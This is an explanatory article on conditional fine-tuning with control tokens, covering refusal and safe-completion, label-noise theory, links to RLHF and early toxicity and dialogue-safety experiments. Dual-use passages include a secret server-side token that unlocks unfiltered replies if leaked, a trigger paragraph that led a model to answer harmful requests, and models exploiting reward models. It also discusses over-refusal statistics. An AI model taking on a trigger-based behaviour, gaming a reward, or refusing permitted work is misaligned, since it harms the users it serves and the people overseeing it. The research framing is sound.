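# Conditional fine-tuning with control tokens for handling problematic prompts

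## What control tokens are and which replies they select

Conditional fine-tuning with control tokens trains a large language model to answer the same request in several ways. Each training example carries a short label, the control token, that marks the kind of request or reply it contains. After training, the label determines how the model responds: one label makes it refuse, another makes it comply, and a third makes it give safe help. This matters most for problematic prompts, which are requests or remarks that are harmful, sensitive or unclear in intent, because simply complying with them could do harm.

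### One question, three replies

Suppose someone types, "How many paracetamol can I take at once before it's dangerous?" They may have a toothache and have lost track of their last dose, they may be a parent who has just found an open packet, or they may be thinking of suicide.

A model that simply complies gives the number of tablets at which poisoning begins. A model that flatly refuses says it can't help, which helps neither the person with the toothache nor the person in danger. A constructive reply is a safe answer that still serves the legitimate need. Here it might give the maximum dose on the packet and how long to wait between doses, urge anyone who has already taken more than that to call a poison line or an ambulance now, and say where to find support if the question is about self-harm.

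Researchers often summarise a model's handling of such prompts by its refusal rate, the share of a stated set of prompts that it declines to answer. That number loses most of what matters. Take 100 problematic prompts and two models that each refuse 50 of them. One model answers the other 50 constructively and the other hands over the harmful detail, yet both have a refusal rate of 50%. Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, use a score that does separate them: 0 for an unsafe reply, 1 for a refusal, 2 for a reply that meets the request safely and constructively, with the total divided by the maximum possible. The first model gets 0.75 and the second 0.25. (The score has a judgement of its own built in, since a refusal earns half marks whether or not a better answer was available.)

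The number of refusals counted depends on how a refusal is defined. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) counts a reply that only offers alternatives as a full refusal, so many constructive replies would be grouped with "I can't help with that". Developers' rules now distinguish the two. OpenAI (2025), in the specification for its models, lists "refusal or safe completion" as separate outcomes for restricted requests. Anthropic, in its guidance for its Claude models, proposes a "dual newspaper test" of whether a reply would draw objections from a reporter covering AI harms or from one covering preachy, paternalistic AI.

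*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) uses a pair of prompts to show the problem with limiting a model to complying or refusing. Both prompts ask for the same electrical details for igniting a firework compound at a distance, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other sounds slightly more sinister. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal-based safety training, answered the first in full and flatly refused the second. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, so the model was reacting to tone. Yuan and colleagues instead train a model to choose between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers other help.

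*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays fixed and only the apparent intent changes, from benign to ambiguous to malicious. High-level answers to the ambiguous prompts were still often unsafe, because they kept the risky framing and could expose useful mechanisms or weak points. Answers that first recast the request as a safer task, and then dealt with that task concretely, were unsafe much less often. GPT-5.4 and the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B had comparable average safety, but GPT-5.4 more often stayed safe on all three versions of a task. GPT-5.4 also generated the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, another of the 20 models, graded the replies, so the ranking of models is less reliable than the difference between kinds of reply.

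### The training methods in the background

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) explains that the model calculates each token's probability of coming next, picks one of the likelier ones, and repeats until the text is complete. The model first learns these probabilities in pre-training, from an enormous amount of general text.

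Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. For a chatbot, these are typically prompts paired with the replies the developer wants. The model is still trained to predict the next token, so each step makes the example reply slightly more probable given its prompt.

A system prompt is text that the company or developer running a model places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. It can change the model's behaviour without any training. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, fully refused 38% of a set of harmless prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it.

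In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank a language model's replies. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to score replies based on those rankings, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher.

Preference optimisation methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation) and ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) train directly on pairs of better and worse replies to the same prompt, without a separate reward model. In their DPO comparison, Si and colleagues rank a constructive reply above a refusal, and a refusal above an unfiltered answer.

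Si and colleagues object that all of these training methods normally produce a model with one way of behaving, so an operator who wants a stricter or looser model has to train another. Conditional fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning in which the model learns to produce each reply given not only the prompt but also a control token.

### From politeness tags to control codes

*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to machine translation. English has one "you" where German has the familiar *du* and the polite *Sie*, so an English sentence often doesn't show which one the translation should use. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) wrote rules to detect the form of address in the German half of 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles. They added a tag to the end of the English half,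 T for familiar and V for polite. At run time, the user chooses the tag.

On 2,000 sentences with a "you" in the English, the system produced 351 polite translations and 1,471 familiar ones without a tag. With the polite tag, it produced 1,728 polite and 64 familiar. The rest were neutral in both cases.

Sennrich and colleagues also anticipated problems that recur with chatbots. They left the tag off about half the time in training, so that translation would not suffer when a user supplied none. A model's default behaviour is what it does without a control token, and training examples without tokens help to shape it. The researchers also put random tags on half the sentences that had no form of address, so that the system would learn to ignore an irrelevant tag. The tag remained a soft constraint. The system translated "You foolish boy" in the familiar form even with the polite tag, because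 the words themselves so strongly suggested familiarity.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, moved the idea from translation to general text. CTRL is a language model with 1.63 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and its developers at Salesforce put a "control code" in front of the text throughout pre-training. An ordinary language model learns p(y), the probability of a text y. CTRL learns p(y | c), the probability of the text given a code c, one token at a time:

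p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | y₁, c) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, c)

The code appears in every factor, so it can affect every token, including the first. Most codes named the source of the text, such as Wikipedia or a particular forum, and a few named a task, such as translation. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) puts the total at around 50. Given the same opening words, "A knife", the model wrote a scene of terror under the Horror code and a satisfied customer's review of kitchenware under the Reviews code.

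Conditional fine-tuning applies the same formula to a reply. The model learns p(y | x, c), where x is the user's prompt, y is the reply and c is the control token. The 2019 control codes steered style and subject matter, but for a problematic prompt, c has to select between replies that differ in what they provide.

### What the label names

A label can name the type of request. In *MOSAIC* (2026), each control token stands for a category of request. The operator switches on the categories that should lead to refusal, and the model is supposed to refuse only when the prompt falls under one of them. The safety labels in ProsocialDialog, a dataset of conversations about problematic remarks, also describe what the user said. Such a label does not necessarily determine the reply. "Possible self-harm" fairly describes the paracetamol question, but either a flat refusal or a constructive reply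 could follow it, so the training examples have to establish which reply goes with the label.

A control token can instead indicate the type of reply. Si and colleagues use one token for a constructive reply, one for an unfiltered reply and one for a refusal. Their training set pairs each problematic prompt with all three replies, so the model needs the token to predict which one follows.

The label can also describe the quality of the reply. SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues published in 2023 and Jain and colleagues place in the same family of methods, uses a classifier to score replies on seven attributes, then fine-tunes the model on the replies and their scores. The operator can then request high scores at run time, and mediocre replies can stay in the training data with accurate labels. CTRL had a similar label, a star rating after the Reviews code, which *Plug and Play Language Models*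 used to generate positive or negative text. Those stars rated the product, however, so a badly written review could still have a high rating.

The categories can overlap. In one version of Jain and colleagues' method, each reason to refuse has its own refusal token, so the token describes both the request and the reply. It is still useful to check whether an experiment's labels mark harmful requests, refusals or good replies, because learning to recognise harmful requests does not by itself teach a model to produce good replies.

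### Who provides the token

A supplied token is placed in the context before the model replies, either by the operator or by a separate classifier the operator uses. A predicted token is generated by the model itself, usually just before its reply. The two kinds of token appear in different places in a training example. The left-hand example below comes from Si and colleagues. The right-hand one is an illustrative question and answer from Jain and colleagues, set out in their training format.

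| Part of the example | Supplied token (Si and colleagues) | Predicted token (Jain and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | rfcd91bo | no control token |
| User's prompt | How can I make an untraceable weapon? | When did George Orwell write "The Invisible Man"? |
| Reply to learn | A lawful answer, beginning with the fact that such weapons are illegal | The token *refuse*, then a correction: H.G. Wells wrote the novel |

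The string on the left is random on purpose. Si and colleagues keep it on the server, because a user who knew the string for unfiltered replies could switch them on. On the right the token belongs to the reply, so the model has to learn to produce it. In symbols, the model learns

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

The first factor is a classification of the prompt, and the second is the same conditional reply as before. With a supplied token, a person or system outside the model does the classification. This gives the operator direct control, but an error by an upstream classifier can lead to the wrong reply to a clear question. If the model predicts the token itself, it doesn't need a separate classifier, but the rest of the reply tends to follow the first token even when that token is wrong.

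The Orwell example also shows how broadly Jain and colleagues use the word "refuse", since many people would call the reply a good answer. It gives no date, because there isn't one, and then gives the user what they probably wanted to know.

### Over-refusal, and two tests for it

Over-refusal means declining a prompt that the model should have answered. It is a common side effect of teaching a model to refuse, and control tokens can also cause it. *MOSAIC* warns that a model may learn to refuse harmless requests merely because control tokens are present. To counter this, the method trains the model to keep its output on a harmless prompt with the tokens close to its output without them.

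The more common remedy is to add contrast examples to the training data. These are harmless prompts that closely resemble ones the model should refuse, such as a question about killing a process on a computer. Without them, a model can do well in training by refusing any prompt that contains the word "kill".

XSTest measures how often models refuse safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. They added 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, to catch models that score well by never refusing anything. They call these unsafe prompts "contrasts", a term that refers to the safe prompts in refusal training. Human annotators sorted each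 reply into full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 questions whose setting made them safe, including one about killing an opponent in *Call of Duty*. Mistral's 7B model refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied with some of the most unsafe ones. All the prompts are single-sentence questions in English, and Röttger and colleagues do not present the unsafe ones as a full safety test.

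CoCoNot, which Brahman and colleagues released in 2024, is broader. According to Jain and colleagues, its test set has 1,000 prompts that a model should decline and 379 harmless contrast prompts that it should answer. The prompts to decline fall into five categories: unsafe requests, incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, requests the model has no means of fulfilling, and requests that treat the model as a person. Only one of the five concerns safety, so a model can score well overall and still handle dangerous prompts poorly. The training set has about 10,000 refusals but only about 1,000 contrast examples.

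Jain and colleagues used another language model to judge replies on CoCoNot, checked 150 of its verdicts by hand, and found 13 errors. In 12 of them, the judge had counted a qualified answer as compliance where the test's rubric required a refusal, so the measurement was least reliable for replies that partly decline and partly help.

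## What training on labelled examples teaches, in theory

Supervised fine-tuning works by minimising a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(y | x)

where the sum runs over all the examples, each a prompt x with its reply y. The term −log p(y | x) is close to zero when the model gives the reply a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Conditional fine-tuning adds the control token c:

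L = −Σ log p(y | x, c)

Si and colleagues train with exactly this loss and leave the rest of the fine-tuning procedure unchanged, so any new behaviour has to come from the labels in the data.

### Why unlabelled data produce a mixture

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 replies to one type of request, say questions about dangerous doses of common medicines. Of these replies, 600 are constructive, 300 are refusals and 100 are harmful. Ignore the wording for a moment and consider only how often the model produces each kind. If it gives them probabilities a, b and h, its average loss is

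−(0.6 log a + 0.3 log b + 0.1 log h)

The loss is lowest, at 0.90 (using natural logarithms), when a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and h = 0.1. A model that was constructive 98% of the time and split the other 2% evenly between the other two kinds of reply would serve people far better, but its loss would be 1.85 because it would assign very low probability to 400 of the 1,000 training replies. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the data, and a model that matches them gives harmful replies 10% of the time.

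Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe this in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log (q(y) / p(y))

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Supervised training minimises KL(data ‖ model), so a model that fits the data perfectly reproduces it, including its faults.

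### What the labels separate, and what they miss

Suppose a classifier labels the same 1,000 replies. It labels 95% of the constructive replies "constructive", but mistakenly gives 5% of the refusals and 5% of the harmful replies the same label. It labels the rest "other".

| Kind of reply | All the data | Labelled "constructive" | Labelled "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 600 | 570 | 30 |
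| Refusal | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| Harmful | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 590 | 410 |
| Harmful share | 10% | 0.8% | 23% |

Conditional fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the replies under each label separately. Five of the 590 replies labelled "constructive" are harmful, so a model that fits the data will give harmful replies about 0.8% of the time when it is given that token. More training on the same data won't lower this rate, because the loss treats the mislabelled replies like any others.

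When the two labels are weighted by how common they are (59% and 41%), the harmful share of replies is still 10%, so all of the improvement comes from choosing the label. If the model generates its own token at the frequency it learned from the data and then replies accordingly, 10% of its replies overall are still harmful. To lower that share, someone has to intervene, for example by blocking the "other" token.

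The height of the floor depends on the mix of replies as well as the accuracy of the labels. If only 50 of the 1,000 replies were constructive and the labels were still 95% accurate, 47.5 constructive replies and 47.5 others would carry the "constructive" label on average, so half of the examples the model learned from under that label would be mislabelled.

For a sense of scale, Si and colleagues checked 2,540 verdicts of their own safety classifier by hand. It was right on 99.6% of unsafe replies, 98.9% of refusals and 94.7% of constructive replies. If a classifier with those error rates labelled the example above, and every misread refusal or harmful reply ended up as "constructive", the harmful share under that label would be about 0.07%. (They used the classifier only for evaluation. In their training data, the label records which instruction produced the reply, so noise enters wherever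 the model that wrote the replies failed to follow the instruction.)

These calculations optimistically assume that errors fall at random. A classifier may instead regularly miss one sort of harm, such as dangerous advice in a kindly tone. The share could then be many times higher on certain prompts, even if the average were still 0.8%.

Research on image generators supports the idea of a floor and also offers a way to get below it. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (2018) studies generative adversarial networks (GANs) that learn to produce images of a requested class. It shows that standard training on randomly corrupted labels yields a generator for the corrupted classes. *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) aims to learn the clean classes instead, by including in training a model of the probability of each observed label given the true one. The floor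 therefore applies to uncorrected noise. Correcting the noise for chatbot replies would require a good estimate of how often the labeller mislabels each kind of reply.

### When a token teaches nothing

Accurate labels can still be useless. Imagine a training set in which every question about dangerous doses has the token "refuse" and a refusal, while every question about cooking has the token "comply" and a recipe. The prompt alone fixes the label, so

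p(y | x, c) = p(y | x)

and a model that ignores the token can reach the same loss as one that uses it. After training, an operator puts "comply" in front of a question about doses. No training example has that combination. The model might comply or refuse, and the loss gives no reason to expect one over the other, since both behaviours fit the data equally well.

The amount by which a token can lower the loss measures how much there is to learn from it. In the medicine example, the best possible loss over kinds of reply falls from 0.90 without labels to 0.42 with them. The difference, 0.48, is the information the label adds about the reply beyond what the prompt already gives. If the prompt determines the label, the difference is zero.

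The token is necessary only if the same prompt appears with different labels and a different reply for each, as in Si and colleagues' sets of three. A model that ignored the token could then do no better than give each of the three equally common kinds of reply a probability of one third, which adds log 3, or about 1.10, to its loss per example. A model that used the token could bring that part of the loss close to zero. Similar prompts with different labels also help, but a large model that goes through the data several times might memorise which prompt went with which reply, making the token largely unnecessary again.

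A token can also become redundant partway through a reply. Once a reply has begun "I can't help with that", the remaining words are fairly predictable without the token, so the token is mostly useful for predicting the opening words. If the model opens with the wrong kind of reply, the training data may contain few examples that teach it to switch to the kind the token specifies.

Redundancy between the prompt and the token does less harm when the model predicts the token itself. If the prompt determines the label, the model can learn p(c | x) very accurately, which is what it needs to decide when to refuse. The problem returns when an operator tries to override the predicted token, because the training data contain no example of that prompt with the other token.

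### The same formula in RLHF

Bayes' rule shows how a label changes the probability of each reply:

p(y | x, c) = p(y | x) × p(c | x, y) / p(c | x)

Here p(y | x) is how common the reply is in the data and p(c | x, y) is the probability that such a reply gets the label. The denominator is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(y | x) × p(c | x, y)

For the medicine questions, the products are 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 for constructive replies, 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 for refusals and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 for harmful replies. Dividing the product for harmful replies by the total, 0.59, gives the 0.8% in the table. A label reweights the replies in the data, so it can't give probability to a reply that had none.

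RLHF arrives at a formula of the same shape. Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score. If a developer maximised the average score and nothing else, the best model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring reply to each prompt. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that a perfect reward would not prevent it. The standard recipe therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With p for the starting model and q for the model in training, the aim is to maximise

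Σ q(y | x) r(x, y) − β KL(q ‖ p)

where β is the price of moving. A little algebra turns this into −β KL(q ‖ t) plus a term that doesn't depend on q, with

t(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at q = t. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, in which the starting model is the prior belief and the exponentiated reward is the evidence.

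In both formulas, a factor that depends on the reply multiplies p(y | x). The two factors have the same effect when

r(x, y) = β log p(c | x, y) + constant

where the constant may differ between prompts but not between replies to the same prompt. Korbak and colleagues work through a case of this kind in their appendix. The reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, β is 1, and the optimum is the starting model conditioned on its text being inoffensive.

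RLHF and conditional fine-tuning give the same result only if p(y | x) is also the same distribution in both. In RLHF, it is the starting model's distribution over replies. In conditional fine-tuning, it is the distribution of replies in the training set, so the two match exactly only if the starting model wrote those replies in its usual proportions. The base model wrote Si and colleagues' safety replies, but it was told to write one of each kind, so each kind makes up a third of them regardless of how often the model would produce it without that instruction.

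RLHF also has an adjustable strength, set by β, the weight on its KL penalty. Plain conditional fine-tuning lacks this because a control token is normally either present or absent. In the medicine example, suppose the reward is log 0.95 for constructive replies and log 0.05 for the others. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives harmful replies 0.8% of the time. Halving β squares the factors of 0.95 and 0.05 that reweight the replies, which reduces the harmful share to about 0.05%.

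Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, provide such a strength for image generators. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the class label and one without it, and the sampler moves further in the direction in which the label shifted the prediction. In the notation used here, the ideal result is

p(y | x) × p(c | x, y)^(w + 1)

up to scaling, where w is the strength of the guidance. Setting w = 1 has the same effect on paper as halving β. The images become more typical of their class and less varied as w rises. Ho and Salimans caution that predictions from a real network need not match this formula exactly, and the method requires a model that works properly without the label.

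The result for RLHF is also an idealisation, because it describes an optimum that training may never reach. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, once the model has moved a set distance, and the Bayesian result is "only suggestive" of what happens in practice.

### Fixed data against the model's own samples

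Conditional fine-tuning trains the model on replies that exist before training starts. In RLHF, the model writes new replies throughout training and a reward model scores them, so the model gets feedback on its own mistakes and can build on good replies that were rare at first.

This freedom is also a risk, because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can find and exploit replies that the reward model scores too highly. Errors in a fixed set of labels also do harm, but training on those labels doesn't search for more errors.

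The two methods also measure distance from the target in opposite directions. Supervised training minimises KL(data ‖ model), which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to a reply that the data contain. RLHF with a KL penalty minimises KL(model ‖ target), which becomes very large if the model often produces replies that are very improbable under the target. If the model can match its target exactly, both directions give the same optimum. If it can't, supervised training tends to make it cover everything in the data, including bad replies, while RLHF may make it lose some good replies in order to avoid bad ones.

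The closest formal study of what fixed data can teach comes from robotics and control. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) analyse a method that learns from a fixed log of past behaviour. The model learns to predict each action from the current situation and the return, which is the total reward of the whole sequence. At run time, the operator asks for a high return. The return serves as a control token, and by the same Bayes formula, the model learns the logged behaviour reweighted by how likely each action was to lead to that return.

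Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, if the operator keeps the request consistent with the reward already earned, the average return falls short of the one requested by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In this bound, α is the smallest share, across starting points, of logged sequences that earned the requested return, H is the number of steps, and ε is how often an action doesn't have its normal outcome. The bound describes the worst case, but some cases come close to it. The guarantee is weak for labels that are rare or depend on luck.

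The problem with luck can also arise with chatbot ratings. If a cautious answer to the medicine question always gets four stars, while a reckless one gets five stars one time in ten and one star otherwise, only reckless answers get the five-star label. A model given the "five stars" token therefore produces only reckless answers, even though they average 1.4 stars. RLHF with the average rating as its reward would favour the cautious answer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example of the same problem with a safe action and a gamble. Labels based on reading the reply, rather than on what happened afterwards, largely avoid this problem.

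Asking for something better than the data contain is a separate problem. If the training labels run from one to five stars and an operator requests six, p(c | x) is zero, Bayes' rule gives no answer, and the model has to extrapolate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem in a simulation where a point had to reach a goal at the centre of a plane. The logged paths came from a random walk, and a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, so almost no path had a positive return. Neither of the two return-conditioned methods they tried learned to get a positive return. Both did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal and the log had many partial successes.

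They also show that, even with unlimited data, the method can't in general join the good first half of one sequence to the good second half of another. Something similar could happen to replies. Suppose some replies open with a sound warning and end in bad advice, while others open badly and end with good advice. If each reply gets a single label, they are all marked as bad, and the model has no example of a reply that is good throughout.

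Generating a single reply is simpler than planning a robot's path, because nothing unpredictable happens between one word and the next. The luck term matters more over a long conversation, because the model doesn't control the user's next message. Coverage matters in both settings, so a developer who wants excellent constructive replies under a token has to include some in the training data.

An operator who only ever wants constructive replies could delete all the others from the training data. Fine-tuning without labels on the 590 replies marked "constructive" has the same optimum as conditional fine-tuning with the "constructive" token. In both cases, the optimal model gives harmful replies 0.8% of the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make this comparison for control problems and find the two approaches quite similar when the aim is a high return. Conditioning also lets the model learn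 from the examples that filtering throws away, which helps when the low-scoring examples still contain something useful, and it lets one model behave in several ways. But the model has more to learn, so it may need to be larger.

### What happens when the token is missing

If every training example has a control token, the loss contains no term for a prompt without one, so it doesn't determine the model's default behaviour. Without a token, a model could always refuse, always comply, or follow the overall mixture, with 10% harmful replies, and have exactly the same loss. Its actual behaviour depends on its earlier training and on how it generalises.

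Leaving the token off some examples settles the matter, and the choice of examples decides how. An absent token works like one more label:

p(y | x, no token) ∝ p(y | x) × p(no token | x, y)

If the developer removes the token from a random tenth of the 1,000 replies in the earlier example, the untokened examples have the same proportions as the whole set, and the model learns to give harmful replies 10% of the time when there is no token. That rate is 0.8% if the developer removes the token only from replies labelled "constructive", and 23% if only from those labelled "other". Random omission is the simplest approach, but it is a poor choice when the developer has deliberately included harmful replies in the data.

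Random omission is nonetheless standard for image generators. Ho and Salimans replace the class label with an empty marker at a fixed probability, which trains one network to generate both with and without a class. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the same method for models that generate discrete tokens. Both aim to model the whole dataset accurately, so that guidance can use the result as its point of comparison. A chatbot's default output also has to be safe to show to a user.

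Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, had another reason to omit tokens. They marked sentences as good or bad during pre-training but left the marker off a random 1%. They explain that ordinary text has no markers, so it would differ from the training data if every training sentence were marked.

Even with a well-chosen default, a model may come to rely on the label for information it would otherwise infer from the prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this on artificial languages with known grammars, which let researchers check whether a model had inferred the hidden properties of a text. Models trained on texts that began with a statement of those properties were worse at inferring them from a short prompt than models trained without the statement. With a long prompt, the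 two groups did about equally well. If the same holds for chatbots, the default would be least reliable on short, ambiguous questions.

A behaviour tied to a trigger can also appear without it partway through training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a model learned through reinforcement learning to answer harmful requests after a particular opening paragraph. Midway through training, it also answered up to a third of harmful requests without that paragraph, but this share later fell below 1%.

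## Early experiments with dialogue models and pretraining, 2020 to 2023

Early experiments on offensive language only partly supported the theory that a model trained on labelled text and then given the "good" label should behave much like a model trained on the good text alone. Adding control tokens after pretraining reduced offensive language less than filtering the data did, but including them from the start of pretraining worked about as well as filtering, and sometimes better.

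### Toxicity tokens on GPT-2

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) split 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and had each language model write 25 continuations of every opening half. They scored the text with Perspective API, a commercial classifier for rude or disrespectful comments, and counted a score of at least 0.5 as toxic. The table below gives the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation, and the same measure for text written with no opening.

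The baseline was the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Gehman and colleagues trained it further on about 150,000 web documents, in two ways. They trained one version only on non-toxic documents. They trained the other on a random sample, with a token in front of each document that marked it as toxic or non-toxic, and gave it the non-toxic token at run time.

| Version of GPT-2 | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
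|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Non-toxic token | 26% | 44% | 84% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Ban on a list of offensive words | 27% | 43% | 81% |

The token helped about as much as the list of banned words, which needs no training. One likely reason is that toxic text is rare online, so nearly every document in a random sample would carry the same token and the model could learn little from it.

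Another limit of control codes is that a text's opening words can override them, much as "You foolish boy" overrode the polite tag in machine translation. This happened with CTRL, which had control codes from the start of pretraining. Given its Wikipedia code and no opening, CTRL produced much less toxic text than the other models did. When it was also given a harmless opening from the web, the toxic share was 44%, close to GPT-2's.

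### A safety token for a chatbot

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, tried control tokens on Facebook's chatbots, which were trained on Reddit conversations. A safety classifier labelled each reply in the training data, and the researchers added a matching "safe" or "unsafe" token to the end of the preceding conversation. At run time, they always used the "safe" token.

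They tested this on two models. The first had 400 million parameters and was trained on Reddit data with the tokens throughout. A classifier flagged 16.1% of its replies to Reddit messages without a token, 6.1% with the "safe" token and 74.4% with the "unsafe" one. For a model of the same size trained on Reddit data without the exchanges that the classifier had flagged, the figure was 5.8%. In this test, labelling worked about as well as filtering, as the theory predicts. The second model was BlenderBot, an already trained chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning it with the tokens lowered the flagged share only from 10.0% to 8.0%.

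Xu and colleagues also trained tokens for conversational styles. The "calm" token reduced the share of replies flagged by a classifier to 3.8%, lower than with the "safe" token. But human raters found no improvement in 180 conversations from a task in which people had tried to provoke chatbots into saying something unsafe. They accepted 60.0% of replies with the "calm" token, 62.2% with no token, and 21.1% with the "hostile" token. The classifier and the human raters judged different conversations, so the gap between their results on the "calm" token could be due to either the change of judge or the provocation. Human raters did not evaluate the "safe" token.

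Changing the replies in the training data worked better. Wherever the classifier flagged an exchange, Xu and colleagues replaced the reply with an abrupt change of subject. For example, a person who said they hated everyone got an invitation to talk about Party City. After fine-tuning on this data, BlenderBot gave acceptable replies in 75.6% of the adversarial conversations, up from 55.0%. The figure rose to 94.4% when they left BlenderBot unchanged and used a separate classifier, trained on similar adversarial conversations, to trigger the change of subject.

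Reddit probably contained few good replies to hateful remarks that a model could learn to associate with a control token. Later work, including the magic-token co-training of Si and colleagues, kept the tokens but also generated new replies to pair with them.

### Agreeing with offensive remarks

A polite reply can still do harm by endorsing what the user has just said. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads, added replies from two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, and had five crowd workers annotate each thread. Among the human replies, 42% of those to offensive comments agreed with the comment, compared with 13% of those to inoffensive ones. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

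Baheti and colleagues then fine-tuned DialoGPT, a 345-million-parameter model, on sets of about 250,000 threads. Classifiers labelled each reply as offensive or safe, as agreeing or neutral, or in both ways, and each label became a control token. The researchers discarded the replies that disagreed because the classifier identified only about 10,000 of them with confidence, so the model had no token for objecting to an offensive remark.

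In the automatic tests, the share of offensive replies stayed at 29.6% with the "safe" token alone, while the share that expressed agreement rose from 13.8% to 22.4%. Adding the "neutral" token brought both figures below the baseline. Because the stance classifier was weak, two annotators judged replies to 250 offensive threads by hand, and a third person settled their disagreements.

| Model | Plausible | Agrees | Disagrees | Offensive |
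|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 65.2% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 26.0% |
| DialoGPT with "safe" and "neutral" tokens | 84.0% | 21.6% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| DialoGPT fine-tuned only on safe, neutral replies | 77.2% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 18.4% |
| BlenderBot | 91.2% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 13.6% |

The model with control tokens agreed with 54 of the 250 offensive comments, compared with 53 for the original model. The paper's abstract highlights 19% less agreement and 29% fewer offensive replies, but both results came from the model fine-tuned on filtered data. Replies from the model with tokens made sense more often than those from the other two versions of DialoGPT, which may have raised its agreement count because a garbled reply can hardly express agreement.

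### ProsocialDialog: labels for the remark, rules for the reply

*A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2023) separates attempts to stop models agreeing with such remarks from work that teaches models to respond constructively. The second approach needs examples of people responding constructively, which Baheti and colleagues had found to be scarce. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) collected such examples in *ProsocialDialog*, a dataset of 58,137 conversations. GPT-3 wrote the problematic speaker's turns and crowd workers wrote the responses, so the workers did not have to invent hateful or unethical remarks themselves. The conversations started from existing collections of biased posts and unethical situations, such as a parent deciding not to get treatment for a sick child.

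A worker first chose or wrote one or two rules of thumb, which are short statements of a social norm, such as "You should look out for others." The worker then wrote a reply that steered the speaker towards the rule. Kim and colleagues based their guidelines on research into persuasion, and workers were to ask a question before objecting, show empathy, and suggest something better to do. A worker who found nothing wrong replied without a rule. Three workers then checked each conversation for incoherent or harsh replies, and 13.9% of the conversations went back for more work after the first round.

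The safety labels came last. Three annotators read each conversation up to a given point and each voted for one of three classes:

- **Casual:** everyday talk with nothing problematic in it.
- **Needs caution:** something potentially unethical, rude, biased or toxic, which calls for a careful reply.
- **Needs intervention:** a medical emergency, imminent danger or another situation in which a human being has to act.

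Kim and colleagues combined the three votes into one of five final labels: casual, possibly needs caution, probably needs caution, needs caution, and needs intervention. The "possibly" and "probably" grades preserve disagreement between annotators. Disagreement was common, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Annotators also wrote a one-sentence reason for each vote.

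Kim and colleagues defined the classes by what the chatbot should do next, because labeling subject matter as unsafe can shut out ordinary conversations about race or gender. During a conversation, the label can go back from "needs caution" to "casual" if the speaker accepts the feedback. It never went back to "casual" from "needs intervention", because annotators were told that a chatbot's reply can't resolve such a situation.

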